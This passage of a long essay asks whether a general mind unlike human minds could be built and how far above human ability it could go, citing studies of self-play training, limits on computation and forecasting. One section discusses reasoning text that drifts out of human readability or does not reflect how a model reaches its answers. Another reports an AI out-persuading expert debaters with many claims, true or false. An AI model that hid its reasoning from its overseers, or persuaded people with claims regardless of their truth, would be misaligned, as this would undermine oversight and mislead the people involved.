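| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one group of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, a program managed 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the program 73% and the team only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule it at the wrong times. As machines improve, then, a person working with a machine may do increasingly worse than the machine alone. The problem would presumably be worse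 with a mind whose reasoning the person couldn't follow.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is too pessimistic. Of the 74 papers behind the analysis, they found only ten that included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, the team did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the team tended to do better than either alone (+0.3), although the uncertainty range included zero. No experiment had varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Go professionals fit Berger and colleagues' explanation well, since they had years to study with the programs and learned at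 the end of every game whether they had won.

Vaccaro and colleagues' average of the team experiments also leaves out the work that matters most to the value premise, which is work that people and machines can do only together, like the Riemann proof. They could include a task only if people and machines could each attempt it alone.

For some work, a narrow tool is enough. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Scientists badly wanted the shapes and nobody could produce them on that scale, so this was an unfilled niche. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or play a simple game. It is some of the best evidence that machines that think unlike humans do valuable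 work, but it is also one of the strange specialists that Kelly predicts.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, extended this thought to all of AI in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects AI to grow as a collection of services that each do a bounded task, including the task of developing further services. Such a collection could in time do anything an imagined superintelligent agent could do, though no single system in it would have broad goals of its own. If he is right, customers will get nearly all the value of a superintelligence from a collection that, like a company, might not count as one.

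People who expect a single mind reply that separate services would leave the work of joining the parts undone. Developing a drug involves choosing a target in the body, designing a molecule, predicting side effects, planning trials and arranging manufacture, and a choice at one stage changes what is best at the others. If a project has ten stages and each handover has a 95% chance of passing on everything important, the chance that all nine handovers do so is only 63%. At 99% per handover, it is 91%. On this view, one mind that understood every stage would lose nothing between them, and only such a mind could fill the gap that the services would always leave.

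The size of that gap depends on how good the handovers become, and developers of services have a strong incentive to improve them. The program that Sourati and Evans built connected distant fields of science without understanding any of them, so a narrow tool can do at least some of the integration. The larger problem for the niche-filling argument is that integration requires breadth, and a broad mind need not be an unlike one. A machine that thought as people do, but had read everything and never tired, could follow a drug from target to factory. People can hold so little in mind at once that they have to work through a problem a few parts at a time. An unlike mind would be necessary only where the parts interact too closely for that to work. The living cell may be such a problem. If it is, hiring more biologists or copying the best of them will not be enough, though a specialised tool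 that models cells might be.

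## Whether a general mind can be built on any pattern but ours

Some problems may need a mind unlike ours, but this supports the niche-filling argument only if someone can build such a mind that is also general. As the contrast between AlphaZero and language models showed, existing machines tend to be either unlike us or general, but not both. Some sceptics think this is because human data is the only route to generality, others because the brain is the only design that works, and others because any sufficiently good mind will end up thinking much as we do.

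### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a machine that reached a very high level with no human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that receives a board position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a prediction *v* of the result. Its weights start out random, so at first both are worthless. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it hasn't yet tried often. The share of this exploration that each move received becomes a second set of probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply the true result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for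 a win. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second, added up over the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third penalises large weights, θ, with a strength set by *c*.

The program improves because the search looks ahead and so chooses better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 50% each, and the search spends 90% of its effort on one of them. The second term of the loss is then 0.69, and it falls to 0.33 if the network learns to give that move 90%. The next search starts from better move ratings, so it explores more useful lines and gives the network better choices to learn from. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate and the games never become too easy.

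AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, a 2025 paper, reports that AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games, far more than any person could play.

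A computer can simulate millions of games of chess against itself because the rules determine what follows from every move and who has won. A business plan is different in all these respects. Nobody can list the possible moves or simulate the customers accurately. It may take years to find out whether the plan worked, and by then people may disagree about what counts as success.

AlphaZero's method was also more general than any network it produced. Silver and his team trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a trained shogi network can't play Go well.

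In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explain why this research did not lead directly to general AI. They say its agents never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards, and most researchers got around this difficulty by turning to human text. Silver and Sutton therefore accept the fact behind the objection, that human data made machines broadly capable.

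Silver and Sutton don't think this will last. In their view, a machine can become competent by imitating people, but new theorems and technologies aren't in the text it learns from, and developers have nearly used up the good text. A machine trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one to the other by experiment, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same. They propose agents that learn continuously over years from "grounded" rewards, meaning measured consequences such as exam results or the strength of a new material. If a person marks the answers instead, the machine can't discover a good idea that the marker fails to recognise.

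Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker, so about 99.9% of its proofs came from its own experience. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But formal mathematics resembles a game, because a checker can verify each proof immediately, and AlphaProof still started with human proofs in a formal language invented by people. Its success doesn't show that the approach would work where rewards are slow or disputed.

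Other researchers have tried to train language models without human examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by rewarding correct results, without showing it any worked examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

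R1-Zero still needed people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model set its own. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model is given two of the three and must work out the third, and a computer checks the answer by running the code. The model earns nothing for setting a task that it always solves or always fails. Otherwise, it earns one minus its success rate, so a task that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This pushes it towards tasks at the edge of its ability. Although every task was about programming, the average mathematics scores of two models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

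Several similar methods have followed. *SPIRAL* (2025) has a language model play competitive word-based games against itself and reports that the skills it learns carry over to general reasoning, but that training against a fixed opponent failed. In *J-Zero* (2026), the system sets the problems, solves them and judges the answers.

The "zero" in these names refers to the last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues began with language models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and their results suggest that this earlier training affected how much the models could later teach themselves. A model that had trained more on code written by human programmers started 3.6 points behind its sister model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

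It is also unclear whether this kind of training creates new ways of reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) summarizes conflicting research. Some studies suggest that rewards mostly make a model choose reasoning it could already produce, while others suggest that prolonged training adds to what it can do. Still others found apparent gains even when the rewards were meaningless. Suppose a model can solve a problem in one attempt out of fifty and training raises this to forty-nine. The trained model is far more useful, but it may be using a method it picked up from people. If long training does add new methods, a machine could start from human writing and later move beyond it. The possibility premise would then be true even though no machine became general without our help.

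Silver now plans to do without the starting point. Fortune (2026) describes him as one of the most dogmatic advocates of reinforcement learning and says he has argued that nothing else can take AI beyond human knowledge. He left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system would learn everything from the consequences of its own actions, beginning with basic movement and eventually rediscovering language and science. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and has since hired several of Silver's former colleagues. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it will run on Google's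 computers.

Ineffable is closer to the developer in the niche-filling argument than the large AI companies are, because Huang and Lin introduce it by asking what it means to build a mind "that is not a copy of our own". So far, though, the company is evidence of what investors will fund, not of what such a mind can do.

Sutton has co-founded a rival, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports their "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations. This suggests a problem for Ineffable, whose system is supposed to learn in an artificial world built to teach it. Such a world can run much faster than the real one, allowing millions of attempts, but it contains only what its designers thought to include. This trade-off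 did not arise for AlphaZero, because the rules of chess are enough to simulate the game completely.

No machine has yet become broadly capable without learning from human writing. That is good evidence that the alternatives are hard, but weaker evidence that they are impossible, because researchers have put far less money and effort into them since language models succeeded. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, says that researchers haven't agreed on whether improved versions of present designs can overcome weaknesses such as the inability to keep learning or to invent fundamentally new concepts.

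### The brain as the only working design

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is sure that present designs can't produce a general mind. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of algorithm, similar to the brain's, eventually will. By his standard, a general AI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, as groups of people do. He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack, and that developers are making up for the lack of it with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

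Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into the genome, which he considers rather small, and there was little evolution between chimpanzees and us. Yet with this one design, unmodified, people invented farming, computers and rockets, and they can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours. Byrnes expects the same flexibility from a machine with a brain-like algorithm. He guesses that such a machine could learn to think at a human level on a single gaming graphics card, and that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less.

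The brain shows that at least one general design exists, but not that it is the only one or that anyone will soon understand it. Byrnes says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do. The genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but its roughly three billion letters leave room for instructions that are very hard to guess.

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful and profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs seldom go unnoticed for long, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which he thought might have a simple proof, though it was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. It has since been proved with a language model's help, and the proof runs to 17 million lines. A simple proof may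 still exist, and formal proofs are always much longer than ordinary ones. But in this case the method Byrnes considers a workaround succeeded before anyone found a simple proof. Proving a theorem is very different from running a company, so this doesn't refute his prediction about language models, but it should reduce our confidence in it.

If Byrnes is right, the first superintelligence will learn as a brain does, but it might still solve problems in non-human ways. Some people have explained storms by spirits and others have forecast them with equations, using much the same cortex. A brain-like machine with different senses, different rewards and thousands of years' worth of practice might acquire methods that no person has. Chimpanzees don't think as we do either, though their brains are built to a similar plan. Byrnes's case therefore counts strongly against a non-human learning algorithm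 but much less against a mind with non-human methods, which is what the niche-filling argument needs.

Kelly, by contrast, thinks that a large machine mind will inevitably be unlike ours. On The Technium he accepts the idea behind Hassabis's reply to LeCun, that a general-purpose computer could carry out any calculation a brain can, but only given unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. He argues that two systems made of very different materials won't be equivalent in real time, so only something very similar to living brain tissue will think very much like a person. He adds that growing such tissue would make little commercial sense, since the closer it came to a brain, the more cost-effective it would be to have a baby instead.

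If Kelly is right, every complex mind in silicon is non-human, and the possibility premise requires only that such a mind can be general. But his conclusion doesn't follow from the limits on time and memory, which matter only if silicon is too slow to do what neurons do. He doesn't estimate how slow it is. Electronic switches work far faster than neurons, which might more than make up for the difference in design, and Byrnes's guess about the graphics card implies that it does. Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, so neither man can show that the other is wrong. Kelly also underrates the effect of training. Language models run on ordinary chips, and learning from our writing has made their conversation hard to distinguish from ours, whatever is happening inside them.

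### Whether good minds converge

Perhaps all good minds end up much alike, whatever they are made of and however they learn. The physicist David Deutsch defends one version of this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood because they can create and criticise explanations without limit. He compares this to computing, where a machine with a few basic operations can be made faster by adding more, but the range of things it can compute stays the same. Our memory and speed are limited, but we can extend both with writing and computers. An AI that could explain things would therefore have the same reach as we do, and nothing it understood would be forever beyond us.

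This leaves the possibility premise intact, since universal computers can run completely different programs and universal explainers could presumably think in completely different ways. Deutsch's argument is a bigger problem for the value premise, because it implies that people could eventually do anything that a mind unlike ours could do.

However, "eventually" can be a long time. Somebody who read the Riemann proof at ten seconds a line for eight hours a day would finish in about 16 years, and might not understand it even then. The proof is within human reach in Deutsch's sense, but we would have been foolish to wait for people to write it. A mind that worked a thousand times faster than ours would get through a century of thought in about five weeks. Bostrom also distinguishes minds that are merely faster from minds that think better. A beginner with unlimited time and paper could find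 any chess move that a grandmaster finds, by writing out every continuation, but nobody would call them equally good at chess. Customers pay for what a mind can do within a deadline. Deutsch's claim is also less secure than the one about computers, which has an exact mathematical theory behind it, because we have no comparable proof that human explanation has no blind spots.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument for convergence. It argues that as neural networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. A network represents each item as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for items it treats as alike. To compare two networks, one can give a picture to one and its caption to the other, find the ten captioned pictures that each network places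 closest, and count how many the two sets share. The proposed explanation is that far fewer ways of representing the world work well for thousands of tasks than for one. The name refers to Plato because the networks would all be approaching a description of the reality behind their data.

Later tests have weakened the case for convergence without overturning it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common measures of similarity between networks increase simply because the networks get bigger. After a correction for size, much of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, though networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

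Even complete agreement between networks would be hard to interpret. They may agree because they all learned from pictures and text made by people, and a machine that learned without us might not agree with them. Two minds could also represent the world identically and still reason about it differently, as chess players do when they look at the same board.

The same doubt applies to a finding Anthropic announced in July 2026, that language models contain a structure resembling a workspace. The term comes from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information at a time becomes available to many specialised processes. If the resemblance is close, training has produced an arrangement that psychologists had proposed for human minds, perhaps because any general mind needs something like it. But language models learn from people's writing, and they may have acquired the arrangement by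 learning to imitate people who already had it. Finding a workspace in a general system that had never seen human data would be much stronger evidence that general minds need one, but no such system exists.

AlphaZero never saw human data, yet it converged with people to some extent. Silver and colleagues found that it had discovered and frequently played all 12 of the chess openings that people play most often, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. It also examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it concentrated on the promising ones, an approach its developers called arguably more "human-like". Yet Demis Hassabis, a strong chess player, described its style as "almost alien", according to The Kurzweil Library's *AlphaZero’s ‘alien’ superhuman-level program masters chess in 24 hours* (2017).

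These observations are compatible. Good players agree when there are only a few good moves, as at the start of the game, and can differ when there are many. A general mind that developed without us would probably share our arithmetic and much of our physics, because errors in either would make its predictions fail. It could still differ in which problems it found natural and which ideas it tried first, and those differences might be worth paying for.

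### Reasoning that people can't read

Language models trained with rewards write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is another sign of whether their thinking is becoming less like ours. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed several languages in one response. The reward depended on the result, so training did not encourage the model to keep its reasoning clear to human readers.

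Mixing languages is not so strange, since bilingual people do it too, and DeepSeek attributes it to the model's earlier training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. But in principle the drift could go much further. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect that machines could find more efficient ones, perhaps made of symbols or continuously varying numbers.

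DeepSeek's experience gives them little support so far. To produce R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these came from R1-Zero and were corrected by people, and DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's report that models trained on such examples performed better than R1-Zero. Writing in a more human way apparently didn't hurt performance, at least at that scale, though longer training on rewards alone might have had a different result.

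*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to measure language drift. It cuts off a model's reasoning about a mathematical word problem before the answer appears, then asks both other models and the model itself to predict where the reasoning is heading. A model that could complete its own reasoning when no other reader could would seem to have developed a private notation. If it couldn't either, the written reasoning would probably contribute little to its answer.

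The second possibility is real, because the written steps aren't always what produces the answer. *TRACE* cites experiments in which a model reached the same answer after researchers had cut short or corrupted its reasoning. Whether the text is unreadable or in fluent English, it is therefore poor evidence of whether a model thinks as we do.

Developers also influence how far the drift goes. People find it easier to trust and correct a machine whose reasoning they can follow, and DeepSeek went to some trouble to make R1's reasoning readable, which it managed without losing performance. A developer would face a harder choice if the unreadable version were much better at something valuable, and according to the niche-filling argument, such cases are where the money will be.

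## How far above human ability a mind could go

A mind whose reasoning we couldn't follow would count as a superintelligence only if it also outperformed the best people by a wide margin. If those people are close to the highest level any mind can reach, a developer could build a very strange mind that was only slightly better than a good expert. Sceptics have argued that such a limit exists, based on physics, biology, mathematics and the time it takes to learn about the outside world.

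### Physical and biological limits

Computing has a minimum energy cost. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

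Researchers have only rough estimates of how much computing a brain does, so we can say only roughly how close it comes to this limit. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that a computer performing 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second could probably do what a brain does, but he took estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ seriously. At 10¹⁵, a brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each operation. If an operation erases about a thousand bits, Landauer's minimum for it is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the brain uses about 7,000 times that. Nvidia's H100, a chip many developers have used to train AI, draws 700 watts for roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which is more than 200,000 times the minimum. On these figures, a brain is about 35 times as efficient as the chip, but a developer can get more computing by buying more chips.

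The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy *E* to pass through at most 2*E*/πħ distinct states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, converted entirely into energy, yields 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and therefore about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second, some 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Nobody could build such a computer, which would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, but physics clearly doesn't limit minds to anywhere near human ability.

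Room for more computing power does not guarantee room for more intelligence, however. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog whose brain ran much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. On The Technium, Kelly argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so reason is presumably finite too. He asks why we can't "be at the maximum", or only a short distance below it.

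A reply to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that intelligence is finite but argues that most human limits come from our being animals. A larger brain would need more energy, give off more heat and have to fit through a birth canal that can't easily widen in a species that walks upright. Smaller, more densely packed neurons would shorten the distances signals travel, but cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they begin to fire at random. In a large enough brain, signals along nerve fibres would also arrive too late to be useful in the wild. Engineers building machines have none of these problems, though they have others, such as the cost of electricity.

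Evolution also favoured whatever helped people to reproduce, which was not always better reasoning. In a social species, being likeable can help more than being right. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that we are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since we filled that niche by getting there first and not by being especially well suited to it.

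The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defends Kelly with a different argument. He compares mental abilities to sliders that are mostly linked, so that raising one lowers another, and cites savants, who are brilliant at one thing and impaired at others. If he is right, engineers who remove the biological limits will still face trade-offs. According to the reply to Kelly, abilities tend to rise together in most people, and some savants function well in ordinary life. A machine could also change its settings to suit each task, which people can do only to a small extent.

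None of this measures how much a mind would gain without the biological limits, but the differences between people are a clue. An average person and a great mathematician have brains of much the same size and design, yet the mathematician can do work that the average person never could. If ability levelled off around the human range, such small differences in brains would hardly matter.

### What a mind can learn from data

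*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), offers a mathematical proof of a limit on learning human behaviour from examples. In the proof, an engineer may use any learning method and has perfect access to examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that picks suitable behaviour in new situations noticeably more often than chance would. A fast general method for doing this would also solve the problem, already known to be extremely hard, of telling whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than guessing.

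This second problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that for the hardest problems in this class, the work grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. For example, if the work doubles with each bit added to the description of a situation, a 300-bit description requires more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that learning from human data will not produce human-like cognition within any practical amount of time.

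The proof depends on allowing the examples to follow any pattern. Michael Guerzhoy objects to this in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Some patterns are practically impossible to learn, such as behaviour scrambled by a good secret code, so a method that had to learn every pattern would fail. But people produce one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is one of these. Guerzhoy adds that any real learning system favours some patterns over others, which a proof would have to take into account, and that "human-like" still needs a precise definition. For much the same reason, the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out superintelligence.

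Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, predicts human choices much better than chance. This suggests that ordinary human behaviour is easier to learn than the worst case, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes how the work grows as situations get longer and more complicated. The theorem also concerns only imitating people, so it doesn't apply to a developer who rewards correct results and doesn't care whether the machine acts like a person. If van Rooij and her co-authors are right, a non-human mind might be easier to build than a human-like one.

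Sebastian Benthall's argument applies to non-human minds as well. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), he models a reasoner as following Bayes' rule, which tells it how to revise its beliefs in the light of data. For two rival hypotheses *A* and *B* and data *D*,

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

The left-hand side is how many times more likely *A* is than *B* after seeing the data. A machine that rewrites its own program can calculate the right-hand side faster and more accurately, but once it has the exact answer, it can't learn anything more from the same data.

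Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After six heads in ten tosses, the probability that the coin is biased is about 55%, and no intelligence could justify more confidence from those tosses. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the probability rises to 88% because there is more data. Benthall concludes that society should worry about who controls data rather than about machines that improve themselves.

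Benthall is right about the perfect reasoner, but people are far from perfect reasoners. Swanson found a treatment for Raynaud's disorder in papers that anyone could have read, and professional Go players overlooked good moves for decades even though the rules contain all the information needed to find them. A machine could therefore go far beyond us on the data we already have. It could also get more data, by self-play in games and elsewhere by reading more than we do and choosing more informative experiments. Benthall's model does make it unlikely that a machine could become superintelligent just by thinking about itself.

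### Diminishing returns

Even if the ceiling is very high, each step towards it may be harder than the last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. He cites an economics study that found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Kelly reports that Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known believers in a coming superintelligence, told him that each further level of ability needs exponentially more computing and complexity. Kelly infers that the effort is growing exponentially while ability rises one level at a time.

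Walsh adds that a machine could keep improving forever and still gain little in total. Suppose it starts at 100, its first redesign adds 10 points and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the machine never passes 120.

Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* helps to separate diminishing returns from a ceiling. He writes the speed at which a system's intelligence *I* improves as

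d*I* / d*t* = *O* / *R*

where *O* is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Suppose that the system does the work itself, so *O* is proportional to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a steady rate. If *R* rises in proportion to the square of *I*, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, but the doublings never stop. Only if difficulty grows without bound as the machine approaches some particular level, as in Walsh's example, does intelligence remain below that level forever.

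Thorstad's evidence therefore counts heavily against the explosion Good described, but much less against the niche-filling argument, which sets no date and doesn't require the machine to improve itself. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018), a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence depends on how a machine compares with people, so a machine can be superintelligent even if its progress later slows. To be superintelligent, Walsh's machine would still need to level off far above us, and his example could as easily have started with a gain of 1,000 points as with 10.

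In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala considers how far a mind could exceed human ability. He draws on research that attributes much of human expertise to recognising patterns and mentally simulating what would happen next. A machine could store more patterns than a person can learn in a lifetime and run longer and more detailed simulations. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

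### Waiting for experiments

Some problems can't be solved by thought alone. Kelly gives cancer and ageing as examples, and he calls the belief that thinking is enough "thinkism". Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything published about cells, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and living cells take days, months or years to produce them. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulation helps only up to a point, because a model runs faster than the real thing by leaving something out, and scientists must then check in real time whether the omission mattered.

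Waiting for experiments could limit how much a superintelligence speeds up research. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years spent thinking and six waiting for experiments and trials. A mind that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. But a better thinker would also run fewer useless experiments. If it needed only a third as many experiments and trials, the total would fall to two years.

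AlphaFold spared biologists an enormous number of laboratory measurements, but DeepMind could train it only because biologists had already measured about 170,000 protein structures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of Kelly's point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he lists the speed of the outside world and the need for data among the limits on what intelligence can do. He still expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

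The need for experiments limits how much a superintelligence could achieve, and so how much customers would pay for it, more than it limits how far the machine could surpass us, because human scientists also have to wait for cells to grow and colliders to run. To be superintelligent in biology, a machine would have to use that waiting time better than the best biologists do.

### A ceiling on persuasion?

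Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that human limitations let machines pull far ahead in chess but in few real-world tasks. At many other tasks, they think, chance makes the "irreducible error" high and humans already perform near the limit. They also make testable predictions, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes in full. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predict the same about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

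The largest test of persuasion comes from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group had a neutral, non-political chat with an AI, and the table gives each group's effect compared with the control group's.

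| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters, who included four world champions, every advantage. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The team then built a coaching tool that let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their lead over ordinary workers grew, but they still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI in the same experiment.

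The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, more claims went with more persuasion. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false.

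This result doesn't fully fit either side's view. Word for word, the best human persuaders may be close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies. But no person can write 300 thoughtful words in a second, and customers pay for the outcome. The AI's advantage here is speed, like that of Bostrom's faster minds, and it doesn't require any unfamiliar thinking.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than the political questions do. But giving money away is against one's self-interest only in a narrow sense, and participants could lose at most £1, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI could talk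 people into something that harmed them.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation. The experiments also used text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers as participants, so a trusted friend or an experienced negotiator might do much better in person.

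### A ceiling on forecasting?

Forecasting is a better test of irreducible error, because the error has an exact meaning. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

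The first term remains even for a perfect forecaster. When *p* is 70%, it is 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25. So forecasters who are already good have little to gain, and it takes many questions to tell a slightly better forecaster from a lucky one.

The gap between machines and people in forecasting has narrowed quickly. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with ten leading AI systems on 99 questions. It combined each group's forecasts and scored the AI group against the Pros, with zero meaning the two did equally well. The AI systems scored −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.9 to +2.4, up from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros' lead was too small to rule out luck. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every AI system.

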